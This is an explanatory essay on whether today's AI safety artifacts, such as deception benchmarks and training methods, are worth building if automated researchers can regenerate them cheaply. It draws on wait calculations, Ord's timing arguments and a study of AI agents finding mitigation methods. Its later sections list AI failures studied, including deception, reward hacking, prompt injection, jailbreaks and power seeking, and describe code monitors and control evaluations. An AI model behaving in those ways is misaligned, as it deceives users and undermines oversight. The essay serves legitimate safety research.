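# The objection that automated researchers will cheaply regenerate today's AI safety artifacts

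## What the objection says and what it opposes

AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, and much of it produces things that other people can reuse. For example, a team with one year of funding might consider building a benchmark for deception. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, and this one would measure how often an AI model asserts something that conflicts with what it otherwise appears to believe. The work is slow because the team has to settle what counts as deception, write several hundred test situations, check that the scores track something real, and document it all well enough for strangers to use. The team could instead spend the year on something else, such as building relations with an AI company or arranging access to its models. The choice is hard because AI systems may be able to build such a benchmark for very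 little money within a few years.

The benchmark is a safety artifact, meaning a durable product of AI safety research that others can reuse. Datasets, training methods and written arguments count too. An automated researcher is an AI system that carries out research steps (reading, proposing, coding, testing, writing up) with little human help. Some people put effort into written, machine-readable safety artifacts today partly because they expect automated researchers to use them later. This can be called the "legibility bet". Critics of the bet reply that automated researchers could make an equivalent artifact from scratch whenever somebody needs one. If that takes few resources, the team should probably spend its year on something else.

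### How close automated researchers are

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, produces a widely shared measure of AI progress called the time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to complete a set of tasks, records how long they take, and runs AI agents on the same tasks. For each agent, it fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human completion time. The agent's time horizon is the human completion time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

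METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can manage, not how long the agent can work alone. An eight-hour horizon also does not mean that AI can do a day of any professional's job, because the human testers come to each task with little context, as a new hire would. The tasks also come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with success criteria that a program can check.

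*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks with checkable answers. A person-year of work is about 2,000 hours, a little over six doublings from 27 hours. A naive extrapolation therefore has models completing checkable tasks of that length half the time in a little under two years.

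That is probably too generous for the deception benchmark. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, which is close to what the team would be doing. METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The same article reports that the newest models are "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, where models a year earlier fell clearly below it. These two findings are somewhat in tension. By either one, models are worse at designing good tests than at writing code, though the gap may be shrinking. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, so nobody can yet do the two-year calculation for evaluation design with any confidence.

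### The legibility bet at its strongest

An early version of the bet was Ought's *Prize for Alignment Research Tasks*. In spring 2022 Ought, an organisation building AI tools for researchers, offered $200 to $2,000 for each contribution to a dataset of tasks from alignment research, the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Contributors described who would use the AI system and for what, specified its inputs and outputs, and supplied 2 to 20 worked examples. One sample task was to come up with new ideas for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows about events that people cannot observe. The dataset was meant to define useful help with alignment so that developers could aim for it, and the examples were too few to train a model. Ought thought it worth including tasks too hard for the models of 2022, since future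 models might solve them.

Ought also hoped to make progress on a dispute about whether AI could substantially help with alignment. It quoted the alignment researcher Jan Leike, who favoured automating alignment research with sufficiently aligned AI systems. Paul Christiano thought that getting good alignment research out of early AI systems mattered about as much as doing alignment directly. Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed with both, holding that an AI capable of the alignment work that matters is already dangerous, so no safe, weak system could do it. Someone who accepts Yudkowsky's view should reject the legibility bet. But they should not find the regeneration objection very interesting either, because it also assumes that people can safely use the work of automated researchers.

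A proposal from 2023 went further and treated the process of research as the artifact. A ten-page paper can take years of thought, almost none of which appears in it. Alignment researchers could therefore keep the edit histories of their documents and code, record their screens, keystrokes and meetings, and sometimes narrate what they are doing while they work. Developers could later train models on these records to imitate how the researchers work. Narration might make an hour of work take 10 to 20% longer, and many people would dislike the surveillance. Once AI can speed up science in general, companies may well use it to make AI more capable, and the hope is that data specific to alignment would give alignment an advantage over other fields. These records are also harder to regenerate than most artifacts, such as benchmarks, because a later system cannot recover a meeting that nobody recorded.

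Vladimir_Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, extended the bet to unfinished work. Contrary to the usual view, Nesov argued that research needing decades of human effort can be worth starting even if powerful AI is only a few years off, because people could hand even a hopelessly incomplete research agenda to early automated researchers. Nesov added that without such agendas, people would have to rely more completely on the AI's own judgement about what to pursue. In Nesov's phrase, present human research "forms the data" for aligning those first AI-driven efforts. Agent foundations, the theoretical study of what it is for a system to have goals and make decisions, would benefit most.

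Nesov's version seems the hardest to answer by saying that automated researchers could easily regenerate the artifact. The artifact mainly contributes human judgement about which problems deserve work. An automated researcher could produce an agenda too, but then people would be relying on its judgement, which is what they wanted to avoid.

More recent advocates have focused on measurement. Much capabilities research (work that makes AI systems more able) has a clear metric to improve, but safety research often doesn't, so AI may well accelerate capabilities research first. Safety researchers could narrow the gap by building benchmarks and model organisms (models deliberately trained to have a flaw so that researchers can study it). They could also write research proposals detailed enough for an AI system to carry out with little insight of its own.

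On 22 November 2026, the LessWrong user frmsaul argued for benchmarks again in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, on the grounds that people can delegate a task even to an AI they do not trust if its numerical result is easy to verify. AI companies already delegate many such tasks in capabilities research. frmsaul grants that humans would still have to decide which metrics are worth maximizing. Part of this is already happening. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes automated researchers built at Anthropic that were measured on public, human-made benchmarks, including one for deception called MASK.

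### The objection in five premises

No single text sets out the whole case against the bet. Several critics each supply a part, and some of them accept the bet in other respects. Put together, the argument has five premises:

1. Later AI systems will be able to regenerate the artifact at equal or better quality.
2. Regeneration will cost little compared with making the artifact now.
3. The new version will be ready before anyone needs it.
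4. The original may mislead, because it carries an outdated framing, meaning the concepts and categories that settle which problem people study and what counts as success.
5. Other assets that the same people could build, such as institutions, trust and access, lack these weaknesses.

If all five hold, the team should leave the benchmark alone and work on one of those other assets.

Yegon Kim's *Alignment Research Accelerates AI Progress* gives perhaps the bluntest version of the premise that redoing today's work will take little effort: if automated researchers work in a much more powerful research loop than today's, a year of present alignment progress may take them a day. Kim applies this to practical alignment methods but exempts benchmarks, because good ones require deep understanding and philosophizing that may be hard to automate. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated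 alignment work*, similarly groups benchmark design with conceptual research, and finds it easy to imagine AI automating the rest of empirical research without automating conceptual research. Both writers expect a great deal of automation, but neither extends the objection to benchmarks like the team's. Kim does warn, however, that nobody should expect a static benchmark built today to work for all future systems, which counts against the team.

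The premise about misleading originals appears in a reply to Vladimir_Nesov by the commenter Charbel-Raphaël, who doubted that present agent foundations research points in the right direction. If it doesn't, handing it to future AI systems might entrench bad ideas, and people would do better to pass on less guidance of higher quality. Charbel-Raphaël also guessed that short timelines make long-horizon research about ten times less useful, but gave no derivation, so the figure shows little more than the strength of the opinion. Charbel-Raphaël's other main point was that deep theory takes time away from governance and the safety of existing systems.

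Nikola Jurkovic, in another reply to the same post, came closest to the premise about other assets. Automated researchers will take up a line of work only if the people directing them, or AI systems those people defer to, choose it. An agenda that the leaders of AI companies do not respect may therefore sit unused, however well written it is. Jurkovic concluded that researchers should care a lot about credibility and about good relations with the companies, which may also want human experts to supervise large numbers of AI agents. Jurkovic also suggested putting off engineering-heavy projects until engineering is cheap, as Daniel Paleka has advised. These points are compatible with the legibility bet, but they add the condition that somebody with control over the automated researchers has to want the artifact.

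The objection holds only if its premises about ability, cost and timing are all true. A deception benchmark that costs ten dollars to regenerate is no help if it arrives after companies have deployed the models it should have tested. Even when all three premises are true, the objection leaves out interim use, the good that an artifact does before automated researchers could have made it. If a team finishes the benchmark in a year and regeneration becomes possible a year after that, developers get a year of testing they would otherwise have missed. Whether this justifies the cost of building it depends on how many developers run the test and what they change as a result.

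The claim that safety artifacts will be easy to regenerate is also in some tension with the claim that misleading ones do lasting harm. If anyone can replace an old benchmark with little effort, it isn't obvious why people or AI systems would keep using a bad one. The critic needs a separate reason for that. Such reasons exist; for instance, developers like to compare new scores with old ones.

### The same doubt from inside the work

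At least one researcher has raised this doubt about their own projects in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, and mechanistic anomaly detection, which tries to flag outputs that a model produces for unusual internal reasons. The researcher worried that now was the wrong time for both, because future AI seemed well suited to automating much of the work. It also seemed quite plausible that people would not strictly need the results to use the first such systems safely. If both are true, it makes sense to wait until AI can speed up the work.

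The second condition matters as much as the first, and it makes this argument narrower than the five premises. Work that people need to use early automated researchers safely cannot wait for those researchers, even if they could do it easily. The researcher's own example was control evaluations, which test whether safeguards would hold even if a model tried to get around them. The deception benchmark plausibly belongs in the same group, because people will want to know whether automated researchers report their results honestly before handing research over to them. It would be odd to get the first answer from a test that those same systems had written.

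On this view, work that is hard to automate safely but makes further automation possible is also worth doing early. For example, it may be hard to get AI to settle what counts as a good explanation of a model's behaviour. But once humans have a definition, such as causal scrubbing (which tests an explanation by swapping out internal activity that the explanation treats as irrelevant), they can more safely use AI to find explanations that meet it.

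The researcher then gave two considerations on the other side. The first was that conceptual work goes badly without experimental results, so some experiments may be worth running now even if AI could run them later. This supports running fewer experiments, and different ones, than a team would choose if experiments were its main product. The second was that forecasts of which research AI will automate early are not very reliable. The researcher therefore favoured a portfolio of projects that does not look extremely different from the one people would choose if they ignored automation, but is still shifted somewhat towards work that AI seems likely to take over late.

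## When waiting for cheaper research labour pays

How far to shift a portfolio depends partly on how fast research labour is getting cheaper. In *You should delay engineering heavy research* (2025), Daniel Paleka offered AI safety researchers a simple way to think about this. If the coding time a project needs halves every year, one that takes 100 hours today will take 25 in two years. Doing it now takes 75 more hours, so having the result two years earlier has to be worth at least that much time. Paleka advised researchers to write down the case for acting now before they start any significant technical work.

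Paleka borrowed this "wait calculation" from space travel. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, used the example of a trip to Barnard's Star. Voyagers may keep delaying departure as long as they expect later, faster ships to overtake them.

There is an exact version for computing. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999), considered a calculation that takes N months on today's machines, when the speed that a fixed budget buys doubles every T months. Someone who waits s months, buys a computer and then starts will finish after this many months:

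s + N × 2^(−s/T)

Waiting brings the finish date forward only if the project, started now, would take longer than the doubling time for the speed of work divided by the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.69). For computers that double in speed every 18 months, the threshold is 26 months. With Paleka's yearly halving it is about 17 months, so waiting would delay a team that needs one year to build a deception benchmark. If the team waits a year and then does the work in six months, it finishes six months later than if it had started immediately, but uses half the labour.

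Even this calculation slightly overstates the case for waiting, because it assumes that the job runs from start to finish on one machine. A research team can adopt better AI tools halfway through, so starting early shouldn't make it finish later. The main reason to wait is to save labour that the team can use for other things. Suppose a large engineering project would take seven months now. The team might instead complete ten small projects in six months and then do the large one in two months with better tools. It would finish the large project a month later than if it had started now, but would also have completed the ten small ones.

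Paleka offered the yearly halving only as a reasonable starting guess, and it is probably too slow for some work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) predicts time horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. These tasks are a narrower class than METR's, on which public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours.

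A doubled time horizon does not halve research time, so it would be a mistake to put METR's doubling time of 3.6 months straight into the formula. *Thomas Kwa's Shortform* gives two reasons. Some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, and an AI that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes longer. Using the 3.6-month figure would lower the threshold to about five months and would suggest that the benchmark team could finish about two and a half months sooner by waiting a little over four months.

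Waiting also saves time only on the parts of a project that automation speeds up. Paleka thought that AI was improving more slowly at generating ideas than at implementing them. If deciding what to measure takes 40 of the 100 hours and still takes 40 after two years, waiting reduces the total to 55 hours, not 25. Theory may fall in between. David Demitri Africa tentatively estimates that automation of well-scoped mathematical work lags automation of empirical machine learning by 6 to 12 months. With a full year's lag, waiting two years would halve the hours needed for a theoretical project instead of quartering them.

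### An audit of five papers

Paleka applied the test to the five papers he had contributed to in 2024, asking whether each was better done then or later, all else being equal. He thought three of them were well timed:

- A paper on extracting part of a commercial language model exposed a security vulnerability, which researchers should generally report right away.
- A long review of open problems in AI safety helped other researchers as a reference.
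- A paper showing that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses requests prompted useful follow-up work, including a method at Meta for resisting attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

The other two papers fared worse. One reported a competition in which teams attacked and defended language models guarding a secret. Most of the work went into building the platform, and the findings depended heavily on models that were soon out of date. Paleka thought a team starting in 2026 could get more useful findings with much less work. The other paper tested AI forecasters by checking whether their predictions were consistent with one another. Good AI forecasters did not really exist yet, so the benchmark had little immediate use. A quick 15-page paper might have been better than the 56 pages the team wrote.

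Paleka concluded that half the papers came at the wrong time, though the individual verdicts come closer to two in five. This is limited evidence, since it covers only five papers, judged by one of their own contributors. Still, the two poorly timed papers mainly produced a dataset and a benchmark, which are the kinds of safety artifact that the legibility bet favours. The audit also did not consider whether somebody else would have done the work anyway. Another group independently did much of the work in the extraction paper and published a week later, so even that paper's good timing may have made the results available only days earlier. However, the work also made Paleka a better researcher, and that benefit remains when somebody can regenerate the paper.

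Paleka gave several reasons for doing some projects immediately. Security research can lose its value if it is late. Other projects remove an obstacle for researchers who will work on a problem anyway, or teach skills that will stay useful. Research on current AI systems can inform an ongoing policy debate, and a demonstration of a new research agenda can get many people to think about it. These last two depend on ideas spreading, which takes time, so Paleka thought they made sense only for people with existing credibility or a concrete plan for reaching the right audience. A couple of these reasons could apply to a deception benchmark, but a team with no idea who would run it should probably wait.

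One commenter read the argument as a reason to prepare now for a concentrated sprint on safety shortly before AI becomes too strong to control, but worried that people might start the sprint too late. That risk is easy to miss when calculating the time saved, because saving 75 hours will certainly look attractive, but the deadline is unknown.

### How much safety work needed stronger models

Researchers who wait also get stronger models to study, and some safety research may be impossible or unconvincing on weak ones. To see how common this is, one researcher collected 521 AI safety papers and blog posts, published between 2019 and 2025, and had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, score them from 1 to 4:

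| Score | What the central result needed | Share of scored work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No experiments on AI models | 12.4% |
| 2 | Models well behind the best of their time | 52.0% |
| 3 | Weaker models were enough, but stronger ones materially improved the work | 32.9% |
| 4 | The most capable models of the time | 2.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol found enough evidence to score 477 of the 521. Only 13 got a 4.

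Scores differed a lot between subfields. Evaluations and benchmarks was the only subfield with a median score of 3. All 43 papers on theory and agent foundations scored 1 or 2, as did 86.5% of the 104 papers on interpretability. Control and monitoring had the largest share of 4s, at 8.9%. This makes sense, since it is hard to test safeguards on a model too weak to get around them.

A theorist therefore seems to gain little by waiting for better models to study, though better AI assistants might still help. Benchmark builders have more to gain from waiting, which fits Paleka's regret about the competition paper. Even so, most of the benchmark papers could have established their main result on weaker models.

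The scores are fairly rough. When the researcher labelled ten papers by hand, the model's scores matched exactly on only five. All the mismatches were between a 2 and a 3, so the finding that few papers strictly needed the best models is more reliable than the size of the middle group. The collection also leaves out unpublished work inside AI companies, where research probably depends most on the newest models. The most cited quarter of papers depended more on strong models, with 7.3% scoring a 4.

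None of this measures how much cheaper the work will become, but a separate forecast rated five areas of safety research from 1 to 10 for how readily AI could speed them up. Alignment theory scored lowest, at 4.0. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities scored highest, at 5.9, partly because they involve more engineering. The ratings combine one forecaster's judgement with those of several AI models, so the exact figures don't mean much, but theory and evaluations were also at opposite ends in the other exercise.

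### Reasons to work early or late

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), by the philosopher Toby Ord, gave a more general account of when work is most valuable. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's future. Ord described one main reason to do work on reducing these risks late, which he called nearsightedness, and four reasons to do it early.

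Nearsightedness means that people see a threat less clearly the further away it is. Someone might spend a decade making self-improving AI safer, only to learn that another risk mattered more, that policy work would have helped more, or that mainstream researchers were going to solve the problem anyway. On a smaller scale, the benchmark team might write several hundred conversations in which a chatbot misleads a user, then find that the deception people worry about happens when agents misreport their work on long software projects.

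Course setting is work that changes the direction of later work, and it is worth more the earlier it happens. For example, a benchmark that shows a popular training method makes models more deceptive can lead developers to stop investing in that method. The benchmark has much less effect if everyone already expects the result. A rough version with 50 test situations might be enough to change course, and if so, the team could leave the careful version until later.

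Ord used "self-improvement" to mean a lasting gain in a person's or organisation's abilities that takes little upkeep, such as an education. The team would learn to tell a deceptive answer from a mistaken one, and its members could use that skill to judge benchmarks that AI systems write later, so the benefit belongs to the people more than to the artifact.

Growth means using labour now to get more labour later. Ord guessed that an early hour spent building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of work, though growth slows once the most interested people have joined. A benchmark might attract researchers by giving them a score to improve. Ord warned that fast growth could change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse. A popular but poor benchmark might similarly attract effort to the wrong problem.

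The last factor, serial depth, applies when work has stages that must happen in order. For example, somebody has to build a deception test before others can use it to develop a training method, and that method needs further testing before companies rely on it. Ord was least sure about this factor because business examples suggested that such sequences need a head start of at most a couple of years.

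Abundant AI labour might make serial depth more important. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) points out that a factory owner who doubles every input can at least make twice as many of the same goods. If two research teams make the same discovery, the second team's effort is mostly wasted. A hundredfold increase in research labour may therefore shorten a long sequence of discoveries by much less than a hundredfold, which is a reason to start the first stages early.

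Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. He was working with a long horizon, as the median estimate in a survey of 174 experts was that roughly human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. He therefore recommended concentrating on course setting, self-improvement and growth for about a decade, then doing more research on specific risks. That decade is over, and AI has advanced enough that people can observe many of the problems directly. By Ord's reasoning, the case for postponing direct work is much weaker now than when he made it.

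### Postponing questions until there is 100 times more capacity

In February 2026 Lizka, a researcher at the organisation Forethought, wrote *Which questions can't we punt?* with Rose Hadshar and Owen Cotton-Barratt. *Which questions can't we punt?* uses the expected growth in AI labour to decide which questions to leave for later. It advises people who study AI strategy, meaning how society should handle the arrival of advanced AI, to concentrate on the early period of the transition to advanced AI. It defines that period as ending a month or two after humanity's capacity for strategic research reaches 100 times its present level. The three writers guess that this might take five years, with a range of about 1.5 to 15.

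If a year of work on a question today will be followed by 100 times as much research before anybody needs the answer, that year adds about 1% to the total. It could instead go to a question that people have to settle sooner. The three writers would therefore assume by default that a question about a later stage can wait, and work on it only if they find a reason to. They put much of the work on aligning superintelligent AI, AI welfare and governing space in this category. Even for these questions, they favour a small first attempt in case they are wrong about what can wait.

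They also make exceptions for work that improves later research. AI might learn to do strategic research with existing concepts before it can invent good new ones, so better concepts could stay useful longer than most other work. A commenter compared this to hiring, which is easier when you know how to do the job well.

This rule mostly doesn't favour postponing the deception benchmark, since people need it before they hand research over to AI, and that handover would increase research capacity a hundredfold. A benchmark for how a superintelligence might deceive people seems much easier to postpone. The rule also assumes that a question will get attention once research capacity is 100 times greater, which is more plausible for broad strategic questions than for a narrow test that few people have thought of building.

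Ord agreed that this was important but objected to using it as a filter. Suppose there is a 50% chance that today's work is superseded by more than 100 times as much work, and a 50% chance that no appreciable extra work happens. It then keeps its full value in half the cases and less than 1% in the other half, so its expected value roughly halves. If the chance of being superseded is 90%, its expected value falls to about a tenth. Ord argued that a project in one category is fairly often more than twice as good as the best project in another, so halving its value need not change which project someone chooses.

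Ord also worked out what this means for a whole field. He assumed logarithmic returns, under which the value of a little more work on a topic is proportional to 1 divided by the work people have already done on it. Take two equally important topics, and suppose that later AI research will supersede work on the second with probability p. The best split makes an extra hour equally valuable on both:

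1 / (work on the first) = (1 − p) / (work on the second)

The second topic should therefore get (1 − p) times as much work as the first. At p = 50% it gets half as much, and at p = 90% it gets a tenth as much, so a field of 110 researchers would put 100 people on the first topic and 10 on the second. That is a large cut, but ten people is still more than the minimal hedge the Forethought piece seems to describe. These are totals for the field, so if 30 people already work on the second topic, the next person should go elsewhere. Ord acknowledged that treating AI help as either overwhelming or absent might affect the answer.

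Cotton-Barratt accepted the mathematics but disagreed on two other points. First, a simple discount can hide that the work is useful mainly in futures where AI help doesn't arrive in time. People who work on a postponable question should plan for those futures explicitly. Such futures are probably worse than average, but Cotton-Barratt was unsure whether people today have more or less influence over them. Helping AI research on the question arrive sooner might also make them less likely.

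Ord and Cotton-Barratt also disagreed about whether anyone could be 90% confident that later research will supersede present work. Ord thought such confidence was hard to reach. Cotton-Barratt replied that very fast AI progress would make many things very easy, and that people usually get round to useful things once they are that easy. Someone living before the industrial revolution might reasonably have predicted that humanity would have far more capacity for thinking about space strategy before anybody went to the moon.

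Ord accepted that planning for particular futures was technically correct, though he wasn't sure how much it would change the answer. He still doubted the 90% figure, because people outside AI companies may lack access to the best systems and may need an answer early so that its ideas have time to spread. AI may also become excellent at engineering well before it is good at conceptual work.

Both of them could be right about different safety artifacts. It seems reasonable to be 90% confident that AI will soon be able to reimplement a published training method with a clear score. It is harder to be that confident about a deception benchmark, because somebody has to want the test, decide what counts as deception, and finish the test before companies deploy the models it should cover.

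### A formula for the value of an artifact

Ord's discount leaves out interim use and the harm that an outdated framing might do. The following formula, which does not come from any of these writers, puts them together:

value = U + q(C + D) + (1 − q)W − M

- U is the value of interim use.
- q is the chance that somebody regenerates it in time.
- C is the cost of regenerating it.
- D is the cost of the delay while they do so.
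- W is what the artifact is worth, beyond its interim use, if nobody remakes it.
- M is the expected harm from misdirection, for example if the artifact keeps people working on the wrong version of a problem.

If regeneration would have happened in time, the original only saves people C and D. If it would not have happened, they get the full W. Suppose that U = 10, C = 1, D = 2, W = 100 and M = 5, in any common unit of value:

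| Part of the value | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Interim use | 10 | 10 |
| Cost and delay saved | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Worth if nobody remakes it | 50 | 10 |
| Harm from misdirection | −5 | −5 |
| **Total** | **56.5** | **17.7** |

With these hypothetical numbers, raising q from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the value to about a third, whereas Ord's simpler calculation cuts it to a fifth. The difference comes mostly from the benefit of using the artifact in the interim, which people keep even if someone regenerates it later.

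The cost of regeneration matters little here. If regeneration were free, the value at q = 0.9 would fall only from 17.7 to 16.8. Showing that an AI system can rebuild a benchmark for ten dollars is therefore a weak objection, unless the low cost also makes it likely that somebody will rebuild it in time. Experiments with automated researchers can help estimate C, but q also depends on who has access to the systems and whether they want the artifact.

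The formula gives the value of having the artifact, which the team still has to compare with the work of making it and with the best alternative use of the year. Paleka's wait calculation is the special case in which regeneration is certain and there is no misdirection. In that case, making the artifact now is worthwhile if U + C + D exceeds the work it takes today. If that work is 100 hours and C is 25 hours, U and D together must be worth more than 75 hours. If U, C, D and M are all zero, the formula reduces to (1 − q)W, which is essentially Ord's discount.

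W is easy to misjudge. Following Cotton-Barratt's point, it should be the artifact's worth in the futures where nobody remakes it, not its average worth across all futures. A deception benchmark may matter less than people now expect if AI progress stalls, or more if companies automate their engineering but neglect safety research.

Misdirection can make the artifact worse than nothing. At q = 0.9, this happens once M exceeds 22.7, or 12.7 if the artifact has no interim use. A critic who expects timely regeneration therefore doesn't need to show that misdirection does enormous harm.

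### Whether human and AI research add or multiply

All of this treats the artifact as the main product of present research. Gietelink Oldenziel questioned that assumption in *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (2025). Some people argue that most of the relevant safety work will happen at crunch time, when AI rapidly speeds up AI research and much safety work has to be done quickly. They seem to assume an additive model, in which solving alignment takes a certain amount of research, humans do some of it, AI does much more, and the two amounts add up. If humans contribute 1 unit and AI contributes 100, doubling the human contribution raises the total from 101 to 102.

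In Gietelink Oldenziel's multiplicative model, humans at crunch time mostly direct AI researchers and judge their work, somewhat like supervisors of graduate students. How well they can do this limits progress. If output is human understanding times AI labour, then with 100 units of AI labour, raising understanding from 1 to 2 raises output from 100 to 200. Gietelink Oldenziel's rough estimate is that expertise people build today could be worth about ten times as much at crunch time.

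Both models are deliberately simple, and which is more accurate probably depends on the task. If a program can check the answer, an expert supervisor adds little. On fuzzy tasks, which have no clear, checkable criterion of success, the supervisor's judgement matters more. One commenter said language models helped them only with questions they could almost answer already, because they could then recognise the convincing wrong answers that usually came first.

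Another commenter replied that someone who wants AI to solve a particular problem at crunch time can prepare by researching the problem themselves, which would make them a better supervisor, or by working on scalable oversight. Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check on their own, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning or having AI systems debate each other. The commenter expected oversight methods to help more, because they would let people use stronger models at the same level of risk and would benefit everyone's research, not just work on one problem. The commenter also doubted that a shortage of expert supervisors would hold research back for long.

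Gietelink Oldenziel objected that nobody can say what "the same level of risk" means. Experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from 0.0001% to 99%, and narrowing that range would require the kind of fundamental research that the commenter had ranked second. The commenter answered that the relevant risk comes from a particular model in a particular deployment, after extensive testing, and that it would be enough if two plans worried a company's safety team equally. Gietelink Oldenziel still thought it was impossible to quantify such probabilities scientifically.

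The commenter seems right that people can compare two deployments without agreeing on the overall chance of catastrophe. But a safety team can be equally worried about two plans and wrong about both, so it needs evidence about how the models behave. A good deception benchmark would provide some, and it would also help people use AI on problems the benchmark's builders have no expertise in.

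## Rebuilding training methods and experiments

Suppose the team builds its deception benchmark, and a developer wants a training method that improves a model's score on it. A training method changes how a model behaves by specifying which examples to train it on and what to reward or penalize. An automated researcher can try a method, run the benchmark and see whether the score went up, so training methods ought to be among the easiest safety artifacts to regenerate.

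*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) gives the objection its strongest support so far. In the paper, teams of AI agents looked for training methods to reduce each of ten kinds of misbehavior in AI models. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, and the models they were trying to fix were much smaller. For deception, the target was Gemma-2-2B, an open model with about two billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

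### One run, step by step

Each run deals with one failure. It starts with four agents that search the web for existing methods and read the papers. For every method they find, they add an entry to a shared survey with the main idea, when it should help, and a recipe for reproducing it. Five automated researchers then work in parallel, each repeating the same loop:

1. The agent reads the survey and the leaderboard, searches the web again, and ranks a few candidate methods.
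2. It writes a "mini-paper" about its top choice, covering the reasoning, related work, training objective and data. The system freezes this text before any results exist, so the agent can't invent a justification afterwards.
3. Two AI monitors read the code. One rejects methods that use benchmark data or text generated by a stronger model, and the other rejects code that doesn't match the mini-paper.
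4. The code trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one H200, a high-end AI chip.
5. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result, which all five agents can see along with the code.

The agent then starts a fresh session, keeping only a file of notes on what it has tried. The cycle repeats for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stop improving. Agents know which benchmarks they are working on but never see the test questions. They also know nothing about the held-out benchmark, which is used to check whether the improvement is real.

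For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that training achieved:

(trained score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

Suppose training raises a model's scores on three benchmarks from 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.28. This closes 80%, 50% and 10% of the gaps to a score of 1. The overall score is the geometric mean of these percentages, the cube root of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1, or about 34%, compared with an ordinary average of 47%. If the last benchmark score had not improved, the ordinary average would still be 43%, but the geometric mean would be zero, so an agent can't do well by improving only the easy benchmarks. The system also disqualifies any method that clearly damages the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

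### What the agents achieved

The winning methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, by the figures that Chen and colleagues give for each failure:

| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Contradicts what it otherwise treats as true when under pressure | 82% |
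| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Writes differently about people from different groups | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
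| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

On all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues then used Petri, an auditing tool in which an AI model invents new scenarios to provoke a failure and rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The trained models did better than the untrained ones in almost all of these audits.

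For comparison, 28 people with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety proposed 30 training methods for seven of the ten failures. All of them had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures, and they could spend up to eight hours on each idea. Chen and colleagues implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass that idea. This average slightly overstates the agents' speed, because on three of the seven failures no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average.

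Starting from a human idea did not help the agents either. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that began with one of the human proposals to 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups reached similar scores. On jailbreaks, they also gave each of the five agents a different human idea. The agents explored a wider range of methods at first, but this difference disappeared within about 20 attempts and the final scores were no better.

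For deception, the best human proposal and the best AI proposal had the same central idea, which was to train the model to give the same answer under pressure that it gives when asked plainly, using its own honest answers as examples. This is roughly what we would expect if the objection is right, since people could have skipped the human proposal and got something very similar from an AI a few hours later.

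### What a run costs

Chen and colleagues estimate that running one agent costs roughly $4 an hour, and they paid their human researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours therefore cost 5 × 48 × $4 = $960, not including chips. One human idea cost up to 8 × $150 = $1,200. The agents had to beat the best of several human ideas. There were a little over four ideas per failure, so the human ideas cost up to about $5,100 for each failure. If all five agents were working the whole time, they passed the best human idea after spending about $128.

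Chip time adds little to the cost for small models. If agents run 160 training methods for half an hour each, they use 80 chip-hours, which would cost $240 at an assumed $3 an hour, plus the cost of scoring. These figures exclude the human work of building the system and choosing the benchmarks, but that work can be reused.

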